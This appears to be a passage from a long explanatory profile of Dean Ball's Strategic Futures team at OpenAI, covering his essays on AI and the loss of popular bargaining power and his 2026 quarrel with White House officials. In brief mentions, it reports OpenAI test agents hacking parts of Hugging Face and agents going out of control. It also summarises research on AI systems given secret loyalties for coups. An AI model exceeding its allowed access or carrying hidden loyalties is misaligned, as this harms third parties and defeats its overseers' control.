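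On 16 November OpenAI turned to embedded outside assessments, with assessors working inside the company. This could deal with the timing problem, because an embedded assessor can follow a model from its first internal use. But assessors who work alongside a lab's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the assessors, and whether they can publish bad news without permission. The Illinois rules for auditors would be a sensible minimum, particularly the ban on making payment depend on the result.

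Labs could also agree on limits to their models' capabilities, which a lab could exceed only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. That would turn the triggers Ball wanted into a shared system, but it would need a measure that every lab calculated the same way.

One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next, then taking the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and labs that test on the same text in the same way can compare their results.

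A limit based on perplexity alone would leave a serious gap, because a lab that had reached it could keep making its models more powerful through reinforcement learning. This training can teach a model to complete difficult tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

The gap would matter in practice because OpenAI uses reinforcement learning on its latest models, as the July pause showed. A perplexity limit could still be a useful trigger alongside tests of what models can do and how much research they complete without help.

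OpenAI's embedded assessments fit ideas that Ball proposed before he joined the company. But no published source appears to connect Strategic Futures with the assessments, and many other people working on safety and policy at OpenAI could have developed them.

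## What has the team argued in public since July 2026?

Strategic Futures has published its arguments mostly on its blog, Intelligence Age. Ball launched the blog to explore how a free society should adapt to transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the economy and the state as deeply as industrialisation did. He originally called it AI Futures, but renamed it to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*.

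The blog had at least four posts by 18 November, according to OpenAI's list and the date on Ball's latest essay. All give their authors' views, not the company's.

| Date | Post | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | *Introducing Intelligence Age* | Ball | How AI could concentrate power, and six principles for preventing it |
| 1 October | *The eternal complement* | Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski | What becomes scarce once AI makes ideas plentiful |
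| 28 October | *The future of the firm* | Asirvatham and Mokski | Where AI might fit into a company's hierarchy |
| 18 November | *The Silent Consensus* | Ball | Whether people must eventually hand their institutions over to AI |

In June, Ball talked about proposing legislation, but the blog has focused more on the long run. The closest he came to a concrete proposal in the launch post was a rule for tracing what AI agents do, which he called "bounded legibility".

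### Why people might lose their bargaining power

Ball's founding argument starts from the reasons governments have needed their people at all. It goes roughly like this:

1. A government rules by holding a monopoly on legitimate force. Until now that has required soldiers, police officers and a large bureaucracy, and all of these people could refuse to cooperate.
2. Governments have paid for this with taxes on what people earn and produce, which people had to be willing to pay.
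3. Rulers have therefore had to bargain with much of society, and the modern state grew out of that long and uneven process.
4. Autonomous weapons and robots may soon let a state use force, at home as well as abroad, without willing soldiers or police. AI could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could replace human work as the main source of revenue.
5. Such a state would no longer need a bargain with society as a whole, so most people would have little to offer in exchange for their rights.
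6. People could then lose their power even if elections continued, because written rights are only what James Madison called "parchment barriers".

A president who loses an election leaves partly because the army and the civil service would stop obeying a president who stayed. If machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants and obeyed whoever controlled the software, a president could ignore the result, and voters could no longer resist with strikes, tax boycotts or mutiny. People could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. A government that no longer depended on their earnings would lose much less by neglecting schools or letting wages fall.

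The claim that soldiers' consent matters has good historical support. In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, declared himself the winner of a fraudulent election, and part of the army turned against him. Other troops would not attack the crowds protecting the rebels, though armed drones might have done so on his orders, and Marcos fled the country.

But rulers have often needed only a few people. Ball quotes David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who wrote that governors have nothing but opinion to support them. In the same essay, Hume added that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals as long as he kept the loyalty of his guards. For much of history, rulers bargained mainly with nobles and officers, and everyone else gained little. A state's need for human labour therefore doesn't guarantee people rights, but the end of that need could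 still endanger the rights they have.

AI could shrink the group a ruler has to please from an officer corps to a few technicians and suppliers, including AI labs. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, it acted as a reluctant general might once have done. The refusal was a real check on the government, but one exercised by an unelected company.

### What oil revenue shows

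Oil-dependent states offer the best available test of the part about taxes, because their governments also get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and spend heavily on internal security.

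Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies' operations and kept far more of the profits.

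If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money from AI. A government that owned a large share of the AI industry could fund itself from the dividends and depend less on taxpayers. This is a good argument for Ball's earlier preference for giving shares in AI companies to households rather than the government. It also counts against some versions of the public wealth funds that OpenAI was considering, unless citizens had a firm legal right to the payments.

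Even then, a legal right to a dividend could be another protection that exists only on paper. Norway is the encouraging case, because it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place before it arrives.

Oil states still need human soldiers and police, however, and their rulers fear revolts. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced roughly $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and other benefits, although his government hardly depended on citizens' taxes. A state that had automated its revenue and its security forces would have less reason to spend this way. No such state has existed, so evidence from oil states can't show how badly its people would fare.

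### A balance of power and six principles

Ball argues for a balance of power in which no person or small group can dominate everyone else. He compares this with the thinking of America's founders, who borrowed metaphors from Newton's physics. A solar system has centres, since moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, but these bodies also hold one another in place. The founders wanted ambitious people and institutions to check one another in a similar way.

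He rejects the most radical forms of decentralisation because they could let any malicious person harm thousands or millions of others. He says they would also do little about AI systems that act in ways nobody authorised, and cites the July incident at Hugging Face as an example. But he thinks the balance would be equally wrong if people lacked broad control over the tools they use to express their freedom.

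Ball listed six principles to guide the team and said there could be more:

- People should keep their autonomy and opportunities in using AI, even if this sometimes costs some security or economic growth.
- That autonomy depends on people taking responsibility when they misuse technology.
- A small number of serious risks require collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
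- Wherever possible, laws should help individuals and small organisations and avoid centralising power.
- Human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change in ways that would seem alien today.
- In the long run, society needs ways to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation, with privacy built in from the start.

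The last of these is bounded legibility. It is "bounded" because it covers only high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' physical wellbeing or property. If a small company's AI agent trades electricity, overloads a local grid and damages the neighbours' equipment, investigators should be able to identify the company, but not to look up who asked a chatbot about getting a divorce. Ball thinks free expression requires anonymity and that people should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

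He did not describe how this would work. One option would be to give every agent a sealed identifier, with the owner's name held by an independent body that could reveal it only under a court order. That body would need the name before anything went wrong, so a leak or a hostile government could expose many innocent users. Someone running a freely available model at home could also leave the identifier out, so banks, power companies and others would have to turn away agents without one. That would be a much larger project than registering the customers of a few labs.

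Ball admits that his principles are in tension. For example, his wish for collective action on serious risks can conflict with his wish to help small organisations. If Congress required the developer of any model that can find dangerous software flaws to pay for a $5 million audit every year, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a company with 20 employees might have to sell itself to a bigger competitor. A rule meant to prevent attacks would then also concentrate power. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but attackers could then look for a small company with a capable model and weak safeguards.

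Ball's June proposal to regulate only the largest labs has the same weakness. In August he promised that the team would explain concretely how to balance the principles. That explanation would be much more useful to a legislator than the list.

### Similar warnings from other writers

Other writers had published much of this argument in 2025. The closest version is *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, a series of essays named after the "resource curse" that some researchers see in oil states. Drago and Laine argue that once AI does most of the work, governments and companies will lose their main reason to invest in people. They want to prevent AI catastrophes without putting AI under central control, spread tools that keep people economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions. Ball would probably accept most of that programme, so his launch post is more notable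 for where it appeared than for its originality.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a more difficult problem for him. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. As organisations replace people with cheaper or better AI, those systems could gradually stop serving those interests, even without a coup or a power-seeking AI. The effects would reinforce one another. For instance, a company run largely by AI might outgrow its competitors and then persuade a government that depends on its taxes to relax the laws that keep people in charge.

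Ball mostly worries that rulers will stop needing the public. Kulveit and his colleagues think rulers might also lose control, because a president or chief executive who insisted on making every important decision could fall behind a rival who let AI decide. A balance of power might not stop this and could speed it up, because the rivalry that keeps institutions in check would also push them to hand more decisions to AI. Ball's principle that human institutions should keep the leading role is aimed at the same danger, but enforcing it might require rivals to agree on limits, and he wants collective action to be as narrow as possible.

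*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, describes a faster route, in which a small group could use AI to seize power. The group could use AI systems loyal to one leader, systems given secret loyalties during development, or exclusive access to AI abilities such as military planning and hacking. Its leader might be a head of state, a general or an executive at an AI lab.

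Their remedies are more specific than Ball's. They want labs to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, protect models against tampering and share powerful abilities among several institutions. Labs would have to do much of this before releasing a model, so it falls within the internal half of Ball's job. He set no comparable rules for OpenAI in the launch post. He may have proposed some privately, but publishing them would let outsiders check whether the company followed them.

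### A lab as a concentration of power

The most obvious objection to Ball's project is that OpenAI could become one of the powers that dominate everyone else. Ball took this possibility seriously before he joined. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reported that Ball worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. In the launch post, Ball wrote that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society. This principle is broader than his case against government monopoly, and it plainly applies to OpenAI.

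OpenAI's leaders have emphasised competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is true but incomplete. A customer who dislikes one lab's prices or rules can use another lab's model, and a government can't censor every chatbot by pressuring one company.

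Competition between labs protects people as customers, but it does much less about the danger Ball described in August, that people could lose the power they have as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If three labs competed to sell a government the software for robot police, the government would get a better price, but human officers would still lose the ability to refuse an order. Similarly, workers don't gain bargaining power when several companies sell a cheap replacement for them.

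Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Such limits could help people keep control of very advanced systems, but they wouldn't necessarily protect anyone's bargaining power. Policing a crowd or processing tax returns doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so a model well below the limit might replace the people who do these jobs now.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, written for the news site Truthdig, Torres (2026) raised the more immediate objection that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Ball might reply that companies release products without a vote all the time, and that giving governments a veto could create the monopoly he fears. That defence is reasonable for ordinary products but weaker for technology that he believes could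 remove the foundations of popular government, because people can't protect themselves from that harm by not buying the product.

Ball ended the launch post by saying that no single company or industry could answer these questions and that humanity would have to do so collectively. If OpenAI took that literally, it would need to let outsiders overrule it on at least a few decisions. Ball's June plan for licensed auditors could allow this if a failed audit stopped a lab from using or releasing a model.

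### What people would still be needed for

Asirvatham and Mokski's economic essays are relevant to the same question, since people who remain useful are more likely to keep some bargaining power. *The eternal complement* is about "complements", things that make each other more valuable. For example, a better telescope makes a good question about the universe more valuable, and vice versa.

They argue that brilliant ideas and the ability to carry them out are complements, and that carrying them out takes laboratories, supply chains and "institutional intelligence", their term for the less celebrated work of organising, funding and maintaining things. In Tencent Technology's Chinese translation of the essay, they compare Galileo's hand-held telescope with the James Webb Space Telescope, which cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations in 14 countries. They also cite a finding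 by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

AI is already making it easier to carry out ideas, for instance by turning a sketch into a working prototype. For now, this makes it more valuable to have good judgement about what is worth doing. But if AI also starts to produce important ideas in huge numbers, laboratories and factories might be unable to keep up, and the capacity to carry out ideas would become scarce again.

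Asirvatham and Mokski describe two directions a civilisation might then take. In a "civilization of depth", AI reasons so well from existing evidence that it needs few new experiments. In a "civilization of width", nature is too complicated for that, so progress depends on ever larger experiments and the organisations that run them. Mathematics resembles the first. Medicine is closer to the second, because even an excellent computer simulation can't yet replace testing a drug on large numbers of people.

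They give three reasons why people could still matter if AI became better at both discovery and organisation. People remain responsible for seeking understanding, they may keep a comparative advantage in some work, and different individuals and groups bring a creative variety that may be hard for machines to match. Of these, comparative advantage is the most relevant to bargaining power. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it could still make sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people.

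That argument depends on computing power remaining scarce. If an employer can run another AI bookkeeper for a few cents an hour without taking computing power from more valuable work, nobody will pay a human bookkeeper much more than that. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. People could all have jobs and still have little power, because an employer who can replace them cheaply has little to fear from a strike.

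In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski consider how AI might enter a company's hierarchy beneath, beside or between people. They ask whether companies will have more or less red tape, whether workers will gain or lose agency, whether firms will shrink or widen, and whether pay differences will grow. Their own "teams" at OpenAI, which they began managing at 24, seem to consist of AI agents.

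AI's position between people may matter most for Ball's argument. Today an executive's order usually passes through managers who can question it, delay it or report it to the authorities. If AI carried the order directly to staff or to other AI systems, a company or government department might work faster, but it would lose some of those checks.

### The Silent Consensus

Ball returned to the control of institutions in his Harvard lecture on 22 October, the basis of *The Silent Consensus*. He opened with what some were calling "Black October", a wave of disclosures that AI systems had found serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. He expected AI to cause one emergency after another and thought governments would make much of their AI policy while dealing with them. He wanted to look further ahead because he thought the industry lacked what he called a positive vision of society's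 future institutions.

Ball uses the term "silent consensus" for a belief he considers common in the AI industry. It holds that AI will surpass human intelligence, become better than people at running companies and governments, and gradually replace them as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they like it. He said he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy".

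He cited the labour market as evidence against it. He argued that a believer who was told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. They would also have expected people to have lost much more control in general.

This is a guess about what people would have said, but some real predictions support it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals kept training them. A job usually involves more than the task AI does well, and employers, customers and regulators can take years to adapt.

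Some evidence points the other way. In *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*, Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) described one of the weakest entry-level job markets for graduates in decades and put unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 at 5.3%. If AI replaces junior workers first, total employment could look healthy for years while companies hire fewer beginners. But the figure alone can't show that AI is responsible, because companies also hire less when the economy slows. The Economic Policy Institute, which Hillman and Kirchschlaeger cite for the figure, called the picture "more mixed" than the headlines suggested.

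A larger problem is that employment is a poor measure of the loss of power Ball fears. In August he warned that people could lose their power while still voting. They could also lose it while still employed, if AI made the important decisions and people carried them out. Labour market data can show that many people expected AI to replace workers too soon, but they are much weaker evidence of who will run companies and governments in 20 years.

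A more informative measure would be which decisions organisations let AI make without human approval. Companies could report, for example, how often AI makes the final decision on hiring, lending or large purchases, and how often people overrule it. If people technically approved every decision but almost never changed one, human control would be weaker than the employment figures suggested.

Ball conceded that he could be wrong. He said he would worry if autonomous AI companies started to beat companies run by people, and that many basic principles of liberalism might then have to go "out the window". He presumably meant that societies could no longer have both open competition and human control. Customers and investors who were free to choose would move their money to the AI companies, so a government that wanted to keep people in charge would have to restrict that freedom.

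This is a better test than unemployment because it concerns control directly. It needs a more exact definition, since one AI-run company succeeding in online advertising would mean much less than many taking over banking, manufacturing and defence. Outsiders would also have to check whether AI was really in charge. A company might name a human chief executive to satisfy the law but let AI make every decision, or advertise itself as autonomous while its staff did most of the work.

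Kulveit and his colleagues would probably say that Ball's test could come too late. By the time AI companies were clearly winning, governments might depend on their taxes and voters on their products. Ball could best respond by choosing warning signs in advance, as he wanted OpenAI to do for recursive self-improvement. One sign might be the first time a large company could no longer replace its AI managers with people and stay in business.

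Ball ended the lecture by arguing that people can choose to use AI to extend their own abilities and not surrender control to it. He hoped for "a man expanded", by which he did not mean a transhuman. This is an attractive goal, and plenty of people already use AI to do things they couldn't do alone. But Ball's concession suggests he knows that individual choice won't be enough to keep people in control if companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't.

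No substantial published reply to *The Silent Consensus* seems to have appeared in its first two and a half weeks. Torres' complaint predates the lecture but applies fairly strongly to it. If Ball is right that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI sidelines people, companies are building towards that future without asking the public. Altman and Brockman rejected that future in their essay 12 days after OpenAI published his, writing that people must remain in control. Their public position is therefore close to Ball's, but researchers at OpenAI or its competitors may still think that losing control is inevitable.

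## How free is Ball to disagree in public, and what has it cost?

Before joining OpenAI, Ball negotiated independence for his newsletter, his X account and a book that Penguin Press plans to publish in 2027. He wrote in June that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he published in any of them, so he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He didn't expect to disagree starkly, because he had talked to those leaders for years and thought they shared many of his aims. He planned to keep writing two or three newsletter posts a month. The arrangement doesn't cover his two essays on OpenAI's website, though both carry a note that the views are his own.

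Ball made exceptions for lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. Most employers would insist on these, but they cover much of what OpenAI hired him to think about. If the company started using a new model internally with monitoring he considered inadequate, he could write that Congress should require better monitoring, but he couldn't tell readers why the question had become urgent. He can write more freely about legislation, on which OpenAI has plenty of outside critics, than about the company's own conduct, which outsiders know little about.

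The terms also cover only what happens before he publishes. Ball did not mention any protection if OpenAI disliked a post after he published it, and most American employers can fire people without giving a reason. Firing him over a post would embarrass OpenAI, since Kwon had publicly welcomed disagreement, but it would not break any promise Ball described.

Ball warned his readers that his tone might change. He wrote that as a White House official he had been frank enough to surprise Washington veterans, but noticeably more restrained than he was as a think-tank scholar. He would have to find the right tone for OpenAI too, and he promised to choose it himself. He told The Cognitive Revolution more bluntly that working at a lab changes how a person communicates. He said he would keep arguing against a government monopoly of AI, but wanted others to make the case too.

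This makes his independence hard to judge from outside. If his writing becomes milder, readers won't be able to tell from his posts whether he decided that a company executive should sound different from a scholar or is avoiding trouble for his employer.

Ball wrote in the launch post that posts on OpenAI's own blog would convey only their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions. The later essays carry similar notes, but the notes don't mention who edits the posts or who can refuse to publish them. The arrangement is convenient for both sides, since Ball doesn't have to agree with the lobbying team's positions and OpenAI can disown an essay that causes trouble.

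### What would make him leave

Before joining the White House, Ball wrote himself a letter because he thought power might corrupt him. It set out what he believed and which "red flags" should make him resign. He expected to know better than most officials how to control the AI labs, and the main temptation he foresaw was to use that knowledge because it would help his career.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the OpenAI job was probably more important, so he felt he should write another letter. He hadn't written it yet, but he could already name two warning signs.

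One of Ball's concerns was that OpenAI might give in too easily to the government. He thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatens the foundations of state sovereignty, so the labs and the government will have to compromise. But a business under pressure mostly wants to keep operating, and he could imagine OpenAI taking "the easy compromise" to relieve that pressure. He wants the labs to remain a counterweight to the state, and he would consider leaving if OpenAI stopped being one.

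Ball did not say how much compromise would be too much. He told Labenz that if he specified too much in advance, he might commit himself to the wrong thing. This is sensible, but it weakens the letter as a safeguard, because people can usually convince themselves that they haven't crossed a vague line. Before he started, OpenAI had accepted the government's restrictions on GPT-5.6. A strict reader of Ball's essay of 26 June might have called that an easy compromise. Ball evidently didn't, or he thought he could do more about the next one from inside the company.

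The other red flag was that his team might turn out to be "window dressing", a group of impressive people who wrote thoughtful essays but had no effect on what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't check this. Ball is in a much better position to judge, but even he might find it hard to tell, because a company can consult an adviser often and still ignore his advice.

Ball would not leave over ordinary disagreement. In the White House, he disliked some of the administration's decisions on science funding and skilled immigration, but he stayed because he hadn't come to work on those subjects. He said he was used to energetically carrying out decisions he disagreed with, as long as he still believed in the institution and its leaders. He also said that if he disagreed with all of OpenAI's positions, he would not be doing his job. By this standard, Ball could succeed at OpenAI while seldom contradicting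 it in public.

### The quarrel over Chinese models

Ball had enemies in the administration before he started at OpenAI. In February he had called the Pentagon's move against Anthropic "a psychotic power grab", and in June he told The Cognitive Revolution that some officials hated him and wanted to ruin him. He had also heard a rumour that reposting him could hurt young people's chances of getting jobs in the administration. But he had close friends there too, and talked to some people in government almost daily. He credited this to old friendships and to keeping his criticism narrow; he had often praised the administration as well.

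In mid-July, about two weeks into the job, Ball posted on X about open-weight models and about Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios reported that the administration was trying to balance competition against cybersecurity as Chinese models became more capable. Ball predicted that officials would eventually decide "their best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around using Chinese models.

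Regulatory risk can deter companies from using a model even without a ban. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so officials can't stop one at the border as they might stop a shipment of chips. But a bank that builds its customer service on Kimi has to consider that its regulators might object a year later and make it start again. If officials hint often enough that this could happen, the bank's lawyers will probably advise it to pay for an American model.

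Ball thought the hints had begun. He pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and argued that this had already sent a message to regulated companies.

David Sacks, whom Axios by then described as an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI would benefit if American businesses became afraid to use Chinese models. According to SmarterX, Sacks asked more sharply whether Ball was confessing to such a strategy.

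Ball replied over the weekend of 18 and 19 July that he had been making a prediction, not calling "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" a good idea. Soft law means pressure through guidance, warnings and other non-binding signals.

Around the same time, probably on the Saturday, Ball said that his kind of writing had become impossible on X. He blamed hostility to his employer, not censorship.

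Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence, joined in on the Sunday with his "village idiot" post. He also said Ball overestimated his own intelligence by about 40 IQ points. Michael argued that agencies had restricted Chinese AI through a "democratic process" and not through "some Deep State scheme". This is a fair defence of the restrictions, but it doesn't answer Ball's point as Axios reported it, because an agency can adopt a rule by a proper process and still frighten companies that the rule doesn't cover.

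If Ball made his remark about X on the Saturday, Michael's insults can't have prompted it. Sacks's question and other users' replies are more likely causes.

### Was Sacks right to ask?

Sacks had good reason to bring up Ball's interests. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and a business that can run Kimi on its own computers has less reason to pay for them. Ball was predicting a policy that his new employer would profit from. That could have influenced him even if nobody at OpenAI told him what to say, because people tend to find an argument more convincing when everyone around them would gain from it.

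A prediction like this can also help make itself come true. A bank's lawyers may take little notice of an independent writer who predicts trouble for companies that use Chinese models, but they may tell the bank to avoid Kimi if the prediction comes from a senior figure at OpenAI who used to draft policy in the White House, even if no official ever acts. Ball's clarification doesn't address this problem, because the problem would exist however sincere he was.

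But the suggestion that he was secretly recommending the policy doesn't fit what he had written. Three weeks earlier, he had criticised the administration for controlling model releases through a programme with no published standard. Scaring companies away from Chinese models through hints would be the same kind of informal control. He also wanted AI to spread as widely as possible, partly so that no government could monopolise it.

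His wording still left room for suspicion. "Their best strategy" could mean the option officials would find most attractive or the one that would work best, and a reader who saw the phrase alone might reasonably take it as praise. He also objected only to "ill-justified" discouragement, so he might support some restrictions if officials gave good reasons. That would fit his view in June that open models face real national security problems.

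Ball's defenders argued that such hostility drives discussion into private. Ball would presumably keep making forecasts inside OpenAI and in conversations with his friends in government, where Sacks and other outsiders couldn't question them. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should want a lab's policy staff to post their thinking on X, because people who are quietly shaping the rules to suit their employer have no reason to announce it.

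That argument works much better against Michael than against Sacks. Sacks asked an awkward question about a known interest, and Ball's answer clarified what he meant. People who take jobs at companies with a large stake in public policy should expect such questions, and readers are right to give Ball's views on OpenAI's competitors less weight than they did in May. Michael's remarks about Ball's intelligence contained no information about Chinese models. They also came from a senior official in a department that had tried to punish another lab a few months earlier, so a policy researcher at any AI company could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer.

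Ball had secured the right to publish without OpenAI's approval, but that could not stop readers from treating him as the company's representative. In June he had hoped that people who knew him would see that he was speaking for himself. That hope lasted less than two weeks on X, where most people who saw a post knew little about him beyond his job title.

### The officials' warning

The quarrel was in the newspapers again in August, when the New York Post published an exclusive about it. The headline, as listed in Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, described Ball as a "nuisance" whose hiring put OpenAI's relationship with the White House at risk. The Post reported that he was in a "heated feud" with the administration and that White House officials were warning about the consequences for OpenAI.

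Its sources were the three unnamed officials who also disputed Ball's part in writing the AI Action Plan. One of them called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant", according to SmarterX. But if Ball had been a minor analyst whom everyone ignored, and was now irrelevant, there would have been little reason to warn about OpenAI hiring him. The officials more likely objected to how many people were listening to him.

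Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, thought Ball's essay of 26 June probably made matters worse. He pointed to a passage in which Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI, and brought up the firing of CAISI's new head. Ball wrote the essay after OpenAI announced his hiring but before he started there.

OpenAI replied that Ball's role focused on research, not lobbying. It pointed to Kwon's message of 18 June, in which he said he was "really glad" that Ball was joining. Ball joked about the story.

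The first part of OpenAI's reply is accurate in that lobbying is Global Affairs' job. Before he joined, Ball told OpenAI that he was terrible at lobbying and that it should not hire him for that. But "research" understates a job that includes proposing legislation and shaping the company's policy. The officials also complained about his public criticism, which he could continue without lobbying anyone.

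OpenAI did not apologise for Ball or suggest that he would be quieter in future, but in SmarterX's account it did not defend his right to criticise the administration either. Pointing back to Kwon's June welcome offered Ball some support, because Kwon had said then that he expected he and Ball would sometimes disagree. But welcoming disagreement with OpenAI was easier than standing by an employee who disagreed with the White House.

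The market-news service Newsquawk judged the warning to be fairly mild pressure. Its article *White House officials warn that OpenAI is risking its relationship* noted that the officials had taken no formal action and had spoken anonymously to a single tabloid, which left the White House free to deny everything. Newsquawk expected either a quiet settlement, perhaps with OpenAI redefining the job, or tougher treatment later in government purchasing, contract terms and policy talks. It also wrote as if the hire might not go ahead, although Ball had already started, so it may have relied on little more than the headline.

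Roetzer was much more pessimistic. He thought the administration would keep up the pressure and make life miserable for OpenAI, and he doubted that Ball would stay long "one way or the other". He reasoned that government contracts and access mattered more to the company than any one employee, and that Ball would leave if OpenAI asked him to tone down his writing. He also guessed that people inside OpenAI were already pushing to end the experiment, but offered no evidence.

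Granting such a request would raise the first of Ball's red flags. If OpenAI silenced or dismissed him to placate officials, it would be making the kind of easy compromise with government that he had said would make him leave.

### What the quarrel has cost OpenAI

As of early December, no public evidence connected the quarrel to a government contract, a decision about access or a change in policy. OpenAI and the administration had other disagreements, but several predated the quarrel. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reported a difference over safety policy on 3 June, two weeks before Ball announced his job. The government's request for a staggered release of a new model, the subject of The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, also came before his first day. Officials cited security.

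The two sides also stayed in contact. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone out of control, Michael Kratsios, Ball's former boss in the White House, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report posted by the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll to work on national security, about two months after he left his job as Trump's army secretary (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*).

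By early November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models, so whatever some officials thought of Ball, the administration had not kept the company's next generation of models off the market.

These facts make a serious rupture unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller consequences. For example, an official could take a week to answer OpenAI's questions about a model test instead of the usual day, or leave the company out of an early discussion about a new rule. OpenAI might notice, but it would have little reason to complain in public. The administration has also kept its testing framework secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats OpenAI's models differently from other companies' models.

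Even if the government visibly punished OpenAI, the punishment would be hard to trace to Ball, because the government has had bigger reasons to be unhappy with the company. In July hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face and exposed its internal infrastructure, according to The Harvard Crimson. The congressman and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to the congressman's page, would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. If Congress passed the bill, it would change OpenAI's relations with government far more than anything Ball wrote about Kimi has.

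The clearest harm so far has been to Ball. He lost X as a place for the kind of writing that had made his name, and officials publicly attacked his intelligence and his account of his White House work. Some of his friends in the administration may also have grown warier of talking to him. If so, that would hurt OpenAI too, since his knowledge of how officials think was part of what he could offer.

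### Is he still there, and still candid?

Ball was still Head of Strategic Futures on 18 November, when OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus*, and nothing published by early December suggests that he has left since. Furman University's *AI in America* lists him under the same title for a talk on 26 January 2027, though that listing was up by August. Forecasts of a quick exit have not come true, but Roetzer never gave a date, and the three months or so between the Post's story and the November essay are too short to prove him wrong.

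Mike Kaput, who wrote SmarterX's article, suggested that the first sign the pressure was working would be Ball's newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, going quiet or becoming noticeably gentler towards the administration. The newsletter's archive is a better place to look for this change than OpenAI's website, since the newsletter is one of the places where Ball has the final say. At the pace he promised, he would have published between 10 and 15 posts by early December.

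Ball has been gentler in his writing for OpenAI than he was when he accused the Pentagon of a psychotic power grab. He did not mention the Trump administration in the August launch post, and he described the loss of people's power as a problem that "goes deeper than present-day partisan politics". At Harvard, he began with the cybersecurity emergency and then turned to longer-term questions, and The Harvard Crimson reported no criticism of the White House.

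The change of subject explains part of this. In February, Ball was responding to a Pentagon decision, whereas his team's job is to think about what AI will do to society over many years. He has kept some of his old bluntness. He told the Harvard audience that he detested "the sense of inevitability" behind the silent consensus, but he was criticising the AI industry as a whole and did not single out OpenAI.

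When Ball joined OpenAI, he and the company differed over which state AI laws Congress should override and whether to consider new taxes in response to job losses. But he has not openly contradicted a named OpenAI position in either of his essays for the company, and neither the coverage of his Harvard lecture nor the main accounts of the quarrel mention him doing so. His opponents in the quarrel were all current officials or advisers to the White House.

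One innocent explanation is that stark disagreements are rare, as Ball predicted. He may also be arguing about state laws and taxes inside the company, where he has some chance of changing its position, or he may already have persuaded people there. But an employee who had learned to avoid awkward subjects would leave much the same public record. His terms guarantee his right to disagree, but so far the essays and the lecture give little indication of how OpenAI would react if he did.

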